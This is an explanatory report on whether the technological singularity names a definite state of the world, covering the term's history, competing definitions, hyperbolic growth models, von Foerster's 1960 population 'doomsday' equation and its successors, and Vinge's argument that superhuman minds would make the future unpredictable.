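# Is the Technological Singularity a Definite State of the World?

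## What people have meant by the singularity, and what a definite state would be

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, especially artificial intelligence, starts to change the world faster than people can follow. The idea developed in the second half of the twentieth century among mathematicians, computer scientists and science fiction writers. Some meant the first machine more intelligent than any human being. Others meant a long stretch of ever faster progress, or a date past which nobody can forecast. People nevertheless talk about the singularity as they would about an eclipse, saying that it is near, that it will arrive in 2045 or that it has begun. Everyone agrees that the moon covers the sun in a solar eclipse, but there is no such agreement about what will be true when the singularity arrives.

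The disagreement became hard to overlook in 2026, when several heads of technology companies announced that the singularity had started. The payments company Stripe (2026) wrote to its investors in August that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity", while admitting that the term was fuzzy. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company meant a major inflection point in long-term trends. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, collected similar remarks from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who put humanity only "in the foothills of the singularity". Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, lectured on the subject at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) thought it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". By Kahn's account, he meant scientific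 progress too quick for people to keep up with, whereas Stripe pointed to a surge of new businesses. Someone could accept Stripe's figures and reject Clark's claim about science, or the reverse, and it is hard to tell from the word "singularity" alone which facts would have to change for either to retract the announcement.

### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician, who died in 1957, by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that this acceleration "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

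Later writers often attribute the sentence to von Neumann, but it is Ulam's summary of an undated talk, and nobody knows which of them supplied the word "singularity". In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft of the memoir as hasty and uncorrected. He still had time to change it, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording. Even so, the wording is more careful than most of what followed, because Ulam wrote only of the "appearance" of approaching a singularity and did not mention thinking machines. Both men knew "essential singularity" as a technical term from complex analysis, where it means a point at which a function has no value and no limit, finite or infinite, because close to that point the function comes arbitrarily near to every number. It is not known whether Ulam intended more than a mathematician's figure of speech.

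The idea of the singularity is older than the word. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". In 1909, Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularized the word with an article in 1983 and a widely read essay in 1993. In the essay, the singularity is the point at which the creation of greater-than-human intelligence forces people to discard their existing models of the world. Vinge's reasoning restated a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil tied the word to a long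 exponential trend in computing and to the year 2045.

### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007 the meanings had diverged enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an advocate of Good's version, sorted them into three schools. His essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, written for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, gives each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

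Kurzweil's school, Accelerating Change, starts from the observation that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, from which one can date future inventions fairly precisely. Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, holds that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as it does. Good's school, the Intelligence Explosion, describes a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that improves intelligence. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that progress runs at the speed of transistors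 until it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecaster contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim by predicting anything at all, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim by assuming that progress will stay on its old curve. The three strong senses of "the singularity" are therefore inconsistent, and no state of the world could satisfy all of them.

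The philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of the word and noted that a single author often uses several. He found more than one in Vinge's 1993 essay alone. He also noticed that people disagree about whether the singularity is an event, a process, a long historical trend, or something that matters chiefly because it happens once. Some careful definitions leave this open. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, write of "an event or phase" that will radically change civilization, and the entry on the forum LessWrong allows anything from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. A phase extends over time, so a claim that it "has begun" needs different evidence from a claim that an event "has happened" on some date.

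### State, process, threshold and end state

A tray of water in a freezer illustrates the differences between a state, a process, a threshold and an end state. At three o'clock the water is at 6 °C and none of it is ice. Those values give its *state* at that time. A state of the world is likewise given by the values, at a particular time, of the variables that describe the world. Cooling is a *process*, a change over time that we describe by its direction and rate. When the water reaches 0 °C it crosses a *threshold*, a level whose crossing someone can date with a thermometer and a clock. Some hours later the tray holds ice at the temperature of the freezer. This is an *end state*, which persists because nothing in it drives further change of the relevant kind, at least while the freezer stays on. English speakers use "freezing" for nearly all of these, which does no harm because they can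 settle any disagreement with a thermometer.

AI has thresholds too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This definition makes clear what would have to be true. But no company is likely to face exactly that choice, so the date will be a matter of judgement, and people might disagree about it by a year. The post's title also puts "the Intelligence Explosion" in 2027, but that is a process, and nobody can date it without first agreeing how fast progress must be to count.

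Progress can cross a threshold without accelerating. In one of the simplest models in Sandberg's survey, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence increases linearly. For a long time, machines are so far below people that nobody pays attention to their progress. People are then surprised when machines pass through the fairly narrow range of human intelligence and exceed it.

With these distinctions one can sort Sandberg's nine meanings by what each would name. The sorting in the right-hand column is not his.

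| Meaning in Sandberg's list | What "the singularity" would then be |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | A process: exponential or faster growth of technology |
| Self-improving technology | A process: better technology speeds up the development of the next |
| Intelligence explosion | A process: smarter systems make themselves smarter still |
| Emergence of superintelligence | The crossing of a threshold |
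| Prediction horizon | A limit on what forecasters know |
| Phase transition | A passage from one form of organisation to another |
| Complexity disaster | A crisis, after which growth must follow different rules |
| Inflexion point | The date at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow |
| Infinite progress | A date at which the rate of progress becomes infinite |

No row in the table describes an end state. The inflexion point comes closest, because it lies on a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped path that begins like exponential growth and levels off at a ceiling. But the singularity is then the brief passage towards what Sandberg calls a "maximally advanced state", which comes afterwards. Stripe must have meant something else by "inflection point", since it was not telling its investors that growth was about to slow. Yudkowsky had dismissed the inflexion point as a bare definition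 with no argument attached, and asked what would follow from it. That is a fair reason to find it uninteresting, but it is still more definite than most of the other descriptions.

### Kinds of growth

Several of the nine meanings depend on how growth speeds up, which loose use of the word "exponential" obscures. *Exponential growth* has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. In *super-exponential growth*, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. *Hyperbolic growth* is a kind of super-exponential growth that goes to infinity at a finite date. The table gives an invented example of each, starting with a doubling that takes ten years.

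| Growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 years | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 200 years |
| Super-exponential, always finite | 10 years | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 | 36 years |
| Hyperbolic | 10 years | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 | just under 20 years |

In the hyperbolic row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … years, never exceeds 20, so any number of doublings fits within twenty years. Year 20 is a *finite-time singularity*, a date by which a quantity in a mathematical model exceeds every finite value and at which the model gives it no value. In the middle row, the doublings also get shorter, but their total length grows without bound, so the quantity is finite on every date.

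Sandberg reviews a standard equation that generates such cases, dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, g is a positive constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date (φ = 2 gives the hyperbolic row). Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a finite-time singularity, but only within a narrow range. If knowledge grows at the rate (1 + log X)X, it outpaces any exponential but always stays finite. If the logarithm is squared, X becomes infinite at a finite date. Historical records are unlikely ever to be good enough to tell those two equations apart.

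Sandberg compares models that reach infinity at a critical date with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which contain mathematical singularities that physicists read as limits on where the theory applies. Near the critical date, factors that the modeller left out would take over. On this view, a hyperbolic curve may describe several centuries of growth rather well and still be useless for describing what happens at that date.

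### Two objections

People who reject talk of the singularity may think that rapid, transformative change will not happen, or will not happen soon. Or they may think that "singularity" is the wrong name for the predicted change, even if all of it happens.

The public argument is mostly about whether the predicted change will happen. Fisher and Severini divide it between "transformationalists", who expect AI to alter society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. They trace the disagreement to whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead one can reasonably predict, and what path technology follows in the long run. They also mention some transformationalists who objected only to how the change was described. Put off by the mystical air of Kurzweil's writing, these transformationalists gave up the movement's language but still expected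 much the same future.

The two objections are independent of each other. An economy that doubled every month would be about four thousand times larger after a year, which would change every human institution. But this growth is exponential, so no date is mathematically special. A quantity on a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity two thousand years from now does have a finite-time singularity, though at present it grows by only 0.05 per cent a year.

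The usual mistake is to treat a point about whether the singularity is well defined as settling whether AI will bring rapid change, or the reverse. Sandberg complains of critics who assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, note that infinite quantities are unphysical, and conclude that they can ignore the whole subject. A flaw in that description is not a reason to expect slow change. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they treat each impressive advance as proof that the singularity is here. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that research at Anthropic now moves roughly twice as fast as it used to, with most of the speed-up probably due to AI. That is serious evidence against the view that AI cannot speed up its own development, but research can double in speed without a singularity approaching.

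### Three questions for every case

To keep the description in view, this report applies the same three questions to each attempt to make the singularity definite. The questions are the report's own and should not be attributed to any of the authors above.

1. Does the description give the world a value at the named time?
2. Could people living then tell that it held?
3. Does it last, and is it the same for every observer and every measure?

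Ice in a tray is clearly in a definite state. It has a temperature that anyone can check, it stays frozen, and two accurate thermometers agree. A hyperbolic curve has no value at its critical date, so we can tell without observing the world that a singularity defined as that point is not a definite state.

Whether people could tell that the singularity had arrived is a practical question. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Kurzweil's singularity, an unmistakable break, with Altman's, which begins while people are still in charge and daily life seems normal. On Altman's account, almost any new AI ability could be taken as a further sign that the transformation has arrived, so it is unclear what people would notice if it had not.

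Whether a description holds can also depend on who applies it or which measure they use. A *prediction horizon*, the point in the future beyond which a given forecaster can say nothing useful, moves when the forecaster learns something. Machines may overtake the best mathematicians years before they overtake the best plumbers, so anyone who gives a single date for "AI surpasses humans" has chosen one of these skills or averaged them. Descriptions also differ in whether what they describe can last. Growth on a logistic curve is fastest only for an instant, whereas a level of capability can persist once reached.

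## A singularity with a date: the 1960 forecast of infinite population on 13 November 2026

The best-known singularity with an exact date concerns the number of people on Earth. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students published an article in *Science*. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) presented an equation under which the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the population at around 8.3 billion a month before it.

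The 1960 forecast was about human population, not thinking machines, but it is more explicit than nearly anything written since about the technological singularity. It specifies a variable, an equation fitted to data and a margin of error. It also calls the date a "singularity", in the mathematical sense.

### How growth per head leads to infinity

They began with the ordinary equation for a population free of outside hazards,

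dN/dt = aN,

where N is the number of people and a is births minus deaths per person per year. If a stays constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. The population then levels off along a logistic curve, as fruit flies in milk bottles do fairly closely.

Von Foerster and his students suspected that people are different because they can communicate. Creatures that cannot communicate have to compete with one another, but people can form coalitions until the whole population acts, in game-theory terms, like a single player whose opponent is nature. A bigger coalition may then protect its members better, in which case *a* rises with *N*. *News just in* (Hart 2026), a column by a mathematician on the eve of the date, makes the same contrast between people and bacteria, which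 multiply in a dish but cannot think of ways to improve it.

The authors therefore tried

a = a₀N^(1/k),

with a₀ and k as positive constants to be found from the data. Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k). This is the knowledge equation from Sandberg's survey, dX/dt = gX^φ, with people in place of knowledge and φ = 1 + 1/k. Since φ is above 1 for every positive k, even a weak dependence of a on N is enough to produce infinity at a finite date. Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives

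N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t),

where t₀ absorbs the constant of integration. Solving for N yields the hyperbola

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

The failure at t₀ is easiest to see when k = 1. Then 1/N = (t₀ − t)/K, so the reciprocal of the population falls in a straight line, by the same amount every year. As 1/N shrinks, that amount becomes a larger share of what is left, so N grows by a larger factor each year. The line is well defined at t₀, where it reaches zero, but the formula gives no population there, because no number has zero as its reciprocal.

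### The fit to two thousand years of data

The authors found 24 estimates of world population that seemed independent of one another, running from the time of Christ almost to 1960. A least-squares fit gave these constants:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent, which is small for figures that reach back to antiquity. The authors added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, if each had used the equation with the evidence of their day.

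In the formula, N doubles when (t₀ − t)^k halves, which happens when the time remaining shrinks to 2^(−1/k) of its previous length. The doubling time is therefore (1 − 2^(−1/k)) times the time remaining. With k = 0.990 that factor is 0.503, so each doubling uses up about half of the time left. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the formula implies that the population would need about 34 years to double. Shendruk (2026) gives later doubling times in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, with five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

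The next table compares the population given by the equation with the actual population. The actual figures up to 2000 are based on the dates at which the population passed each billion, as listed in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The last actual figure is from DeGeurin.

| Year | Equation, at the start of the year | Real population |
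|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | about 8.3 billion |

For its first few decades, the forecast was too low. *Papers on World Population*, a bibliography by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, lists a 1975 article in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and Umpleby's own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern dates the forecast's failure to around 1993, when the real population began to fall behind it.

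The growth rate began to fall much earlier. Under the equation, the percentage growth rate is k divided by the time remaining, so it has to keep rising. It should have been 1.7 per cent in 1970, and according to Johansen and Sornette the real rate that year was higher, at 2.1 per cent, but that was its peak. Between 1987 and 1999 the population grew by about 1.5 per cent a year on average, while the equation required a rate that climbed from 2.5 to 3.6 per cent. The theory's central relation, that more people produce faster growth, had broken down some two decades before anyone could see it in the head count, because the population had been far enough ahead of the forecast to hide the slowdown.

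### Why the equation describes no state on the day

The equation gives a population for every moment before t₀, though the values close to t₀ are absurd. One day before, it gives about 62 trillion people, each with a little over two square metres of land. An hour before, it gives 1.4 quadrillion, with less than a tenth of a square metre each. At t₀ the formula divides by zero. After t₀ the time remaining is negative, so with k = 1 the population would be negative too, and with k = 0.990 the formula has no real-number value.

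Like any equation with a finite-time singularity, this one is undefined at the singularity, so it does not predict an infinite number of people on Earth on 13 November 2026. Even if the population had followed the curve until the previous evening, nobody could have used the curve to predict what the next day would be like.

In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact date was a joke. The joke was possible because the calculated date, 2026.87, falls in the middle of November. The margin of error is five and a half years either way, which gives a range from May 2021 to May 2032. The forecast has already failed, even though that range has not ended, because it also specifies how the population should grow before the singularity. If the singularity were in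 May 2032 and the other constants stayed the same, there should already have been about 29 billion people at the start of 2026.

### What the authors wanted, and what people did

The article's subtitle makes the forecast conditional, with population approaching infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". "Doomsday" mocks both sides of the overpopulation debate, the optimists who expected technology to keep feeding everyone and the pessimists who expected famine. It sides with the optimists on food, since people had fed themselves for a hundred generations, and concludes that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death".

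Their remedy was a control mechanism they called the "peoplo-stat", after the thermostat. It would hold the population constant, which they thought mattered more than the level itself. Since nobody was proposing to shorten lives, the mechanism had to control births. In 1960 that meant roughly halving the birth rate, to an average of just over two children per family. They listed suggestions others had made, including legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. They also mentioned emigration into space, regretting that the travellers could not be allowed to return.

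They also extended the curve backwards, which gave a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, several times what astronomers then thought was the age of the universe. They noted that the assumption of communicating people loses its meaning that far back, so they probably did not completely trust the curve's forecast for 2026 either.

How seriously they meant the rest is still in dispute. In autumn 2026, Javier Birchenall published a retrospective in *Science*, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026) responded with *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. By Rocha's account, Birchenall credits the 1960 paper's modelling innovation and early successes and explains its final failure, but overlooks that it was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks it was meant to show that extrapolating a system that can adapt is hopeless,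 and to urge people to act on population before the planet's limits did it for them.

MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, searched von Foerster's archive to find out whether the peoplo-stat meant birth control or coercion. The best evidence in the archive is a letter from a woman in Nova Scotia, written in the month the article appeared. She was pregnant again in middle age, and told von Foerster that overpopulation would soon be under control if the law let women have only the children they wanted. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and promised to use what influence he had. This one reply isn't enough to establish what all three authors intended, but it suggests that von Foerster would have been content with a peoplo-stat that consisted of women's own decisions.

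MacEachern puts the global birth rate today at slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is very close to the cut von Foerster and his coauthors had asked for, although no single authority brought it about. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the worldwide fall in fertility to modern conditions that make childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. Cohen concludes that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This criticism is right about the equation, since nothing in it can produce a fall in the birth rate, but it is less fair to the article, which ends by calling for one.

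### Later curves and their dates

Several researchers have since revisited the hyperbola with longer records and other variables. The economist Michael Kremer looked for its cause in his 1993 paper "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990". The physicists Johansen and Sornette added economic output and stock prices in 2001. David Roodman applied a related equation to the world economy in "Modeling the Human Trajectory" (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examined the population record in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023.

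| Study | Data | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population since the time of Christ | 2026.87 ± 5.5 |
| Kremer | Population since 1 million BCE | None |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | Population, year 0 to 1998 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | US share prices (S&P index) since 1871 | 2067 |
| Johansen and Sornette, curve with oscillations | Population and economic series | 2052 ± 10 |
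| Roodman | World economic output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 (median) |
| Yakovenko | Population, 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

The 1960 paper contained only a suggestive remark about coalitions, but Kremer supplied a mechanism. Any number of people can use the same invention, so a population twice as large should make about twice as many discoveries that everyone can use. Before the industrial era, better technology mostly increased the population rather than people's incomes. Together, these two assumptions imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

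Kremer also had a test that does not rely on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another. By about 1500, when contact resumed, the connected continents of the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, the same order as the populations they could support. There are only a few cases, and the regions differed in other ways, but this is better evidence that population drives invention than another smooth fit would be. In Kremer's model, population does not grow to infinity, because people who become rich enough have fewer children, which breaks the loop from technology back to population.

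Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, builds on this broken loop. Larger populations had produced more technology, which in turn supported larger populations, until population growth slowed in the 1960s. Industrial machinery made up for some of the loss, but economies could no longer turn their gains into additional researchers at the old rate. Alexander suggests that AI might restore the loop by letting money buy researchers directly. His essay concerns whether explosive growth will resume, and "cancelled" describes what happened to that growth well. But the population equation never specified what state the world would be in at the critical date, so there was no such state to cancel, and a revived hyperbola would also leave it unspecified.

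Johansen and Sornette are the most explicit about how to interpret that gap. They regard every singularity as an idealisation that does not occur in nature but signals a coming change of regime, much as equations in physics give infinite values at the temperature where a material changes phase. Their own date was hard to determine. When they fixed it in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050, all three curves reproduced the acceleration of population, and a later date improved the fit to recent centuries but worsened it for the early ones. They arrived at 2052 only by adding oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches. The oscillations add adjustable constants, which nearly always improve a fit, so the agreement between population and economic series on that date is less impressive than it looks.

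They also describe a milder kind of singularity, in which a quantity stays finite at the critical date and only its growth rate becomes infinite. A population that grew this way would have a definite size on that date. Of all these models, this kind comes closest to describing a definite state, but the equation they use as an example has no solution after that date, so the state could not last even within the model.

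Roodman's model includes random shocks to economic growth at every step, so it gives a range of possible dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. He did not expect output to become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the model omits something. He also took it as a reason to doubt that steady growth is the natural long-run state of the world economy, which could explode or collapse instead.

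Yakovenko's results are the most damaging to the original paper, even though his date of 2030 is close to its 2026. He finds a good hyperbolic fit only from about 1700 to 2000. Population growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE and then mildly super-exponential, on a path that would have reached a singularity in 3130. Around 1700 the growth quadrupled in speed, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A forecaster in 1700 who fitted that long record would have predicted a date eleven centuries too late, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years. The two studies use different historical estimates, but Yakovenko's record is six times as long, and it suggests that the date depends on an event nobody could have predicted from the earlier curve.

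For the years since 2000, Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak. In the simplest version,

N = C / √((tₛ − t)² + τ²),

where tₛ is 2030, C plays the part of K and τ is 32 years. Far from 2030 the extra term hardly matters and the curve is the old hyperbola. At 2030 the population has an ordinary value, C/τ, or about 8.2 billion, after which it declines. Unlike the original, this equation does describe a state on its special date, and one that census-takers could check. It may well be wrong about it. DeGeurin's figure of 8.3 billion is already above the predicted maximum, although it comes from United Nations data, which run slightly higher than the World Bank series that Yakovenko fitted. The United Nations' own 2024 projections put the peak in the 2080s, at more than 10 billion. Yakovenko borrowed the square root from quantum physics because it keeps the population finite, and the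 formula makes the decline a mirror image of the rise whatever parents decide.

### Whether a blow-up still carries information

A defender of the 1960 paper can grant all this and reply that the singularity was still useful. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) argues that some fundamental change had to be coming because the doubling time was on course to reach zero in 2026. The logic is sound, since the Earth cannot hold infinitely many people and the population must therefore stop following the equation before the date when it gives infinity.

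Exponential growth also has to stop on a finite planet, but it sets no deadline unless we know how many people the planet can hold. At a steady 2 per cent a year, the 1960 population of 3 billion would reach a limit of ten billion in about 60 years and a limit of a trillion in nearly 300. On the hyperbola, the population reaches ten billion in 2008 and a trillion in September 2026, so a limit a hundred times higher moves the deadline by only 18 years. Someone in 1960 who knew nothing about farming or housing could therefore have concluded that the acceleration would end within a lifetime, if the curve was right so far.

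That proviso matters a great deal, because the dates in the table run from 2026 to 3130. A more elaborate equation of the same type would not necessarily help. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to an equation in which growth per head rises exponentially with population. The approximation holds only while the feedback is weak, so it fails near the singularity. But the exponential it replaces is even larger, so restoring it would make the population become infinite sooner. To get a finite population at the critical date, a modeller has to add something that slows growth, and has to identify it from a source other than the curve.

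The deadline is also only the latest possible time for the change. The growth rate peaked around 1970, more than half a century before von Foerster's date and about 80 years before Johansen and Sornette's. Johansen and Sornette call the transition abrupt because 80 years is about 4 per cent of the two thousand they studied. It is abrupt on that scale, but not for the people who live through it. Their date also came too late as a warning about population, because the growth rate had been falling for three decades when they published in 2001. A reader of the 1960 paper could have learned that the rise in the growth rate would have to end by about 2026, but not whether smaller families or a catastrophe would end it, or whether that would happen in 1970 or 2025.

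## Vinge's singularity: the point past which people cannot predict

Vernor Vinge's singularity is caused by the creation of minds more intelligent than any human being. Its best-known effect is that people can no longer foresee what comes next. The population equation had no answer for its critical date because a quantity in it became infinite, but Vinge's singularity involves no equation, and he denied that anything in it has to become infinite.

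*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) began as a talk at a NASA symposium. In it, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he was a mathematics professor at San Diego State University until 2000, when he left to write full-time. He died in 2024.

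### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman mind.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

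The first three depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on its steady improvement over the previous decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making similar claims about AI for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The range is wide and has not yet ended, but the forecast could turn out to be wrong.

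Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers would then be unable to automate the design of more complex machines, hardware would stop improving early in the 21st century, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also the end of progress. Vinge did not count such an age as a singularity because he considered superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity".

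The event is therefore a threshold, and how easily it could be dated depends on the route. A computer might wake up on a particular day. The third route, in which people use computers to think better, is much harder to date because people have long used tools for this. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, yet in 1993 he did not believe the singularity had happened. He did not say how much more a person and a computer would have to achieve together to reach it.

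### From smarter minds to an unknowable future

The idea that people cannot see past this threshold came from a problem in writing fiction. After publishing the story "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966, Vinge wanted to write a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, quotes his account of trying something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993 Vinge thought that science fiction writers in general had run into "an opaque wall across the future". He defined the singularity as the point at which people have to discard their models of the world, which extends the writers' difficulty to everyone.

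Written out in full, the reasoning has six steps:

1. Technology produces minds more intelligent than any human.
2. These minds take over the work of invention, including the invention of still better minds, so progress becomes much faster and people no longer direct it.
3. To predict what a mind will do, a forecaster has to think at least as well as it does.
4. Human forecasters do not think that well, so they cannot predict what these minds will do.
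5. What the world is like will depend on what these minds do.
6. Human forecasters therefore cannot predict what the world will be like.

Vinge supported the second step with a comparison to evolution. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a mind that ran such simulations even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

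The later steps require more than speed. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching a single human insight. A fast human mind would do a great deal before we caught up, but given time we could follow what it had done. The claim that we could not follow a superhuman mind at all therefore requires strong superhumanity.

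The essay leaves the third step implicit. This reasoning underlies the strong claim of the Event Horizon school. It holds well enough for exact actions, but as LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* points out, it does not rule out every prediction. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win and could be fairly confident that it would beat most people.

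Arbital develops this point with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You therefore assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves on any given turn, yet you would much rather play RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A forecaster can therefore be equally uncertain about each move two opponents will make and still have very different, well-founded beliefs about how the game will end.

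This reply works only if we know what the superior mind is trying to do. In chess we know the goal, but a superintelligence might have one that nobody intended. Arbital answers that people could still recognise means without knowing ends. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, whatever the power was for. We would learn that the machine needed energy, but very little about what the world would look like once the machine had finished.

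### What a black hole's horizon is

Vinge's opaque wall resembles the event horizon of a black hole, and later writers made the comparison explicit. But a black hole's horizon and its singularity are in different places. A press summary in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* merges them when it refers to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole".

The singularity is at the centre of a black hole, where general relativity gives matter an infinite density and the theory breaks down. The event horizon is a surface further out, enclosing the region from which light can never reach a distant observer, so physicists define it by what people outside can receive. Relativity still works there. If an astronaut fell feet first into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which has about four million times the mass of the sun, the pull on the feet at the horizon would exceed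 the pull on the head by roughly a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, too little to feel. The astronaut would meet no wall or flash, and would reach the singularity about half a minute later. A black hole only a few times heavier than the sun would tear the astronaut apart before the horizon, but only because its pull changes so steeply over the length of a body.

Vinge explained in 1998 that he meant "singularity" as it is used in general relativity, for "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to take over. That corresponds to the centre of a black hole. But what he wrote about the wall concerns what people can see from outside, which corresponds to the horizon. If the technological singularity is like a horizon, people who live through it need not notice anything special on the day. Ordinary daily life was therefore no objection to the metaphor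 when Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was already "past the event horizon".

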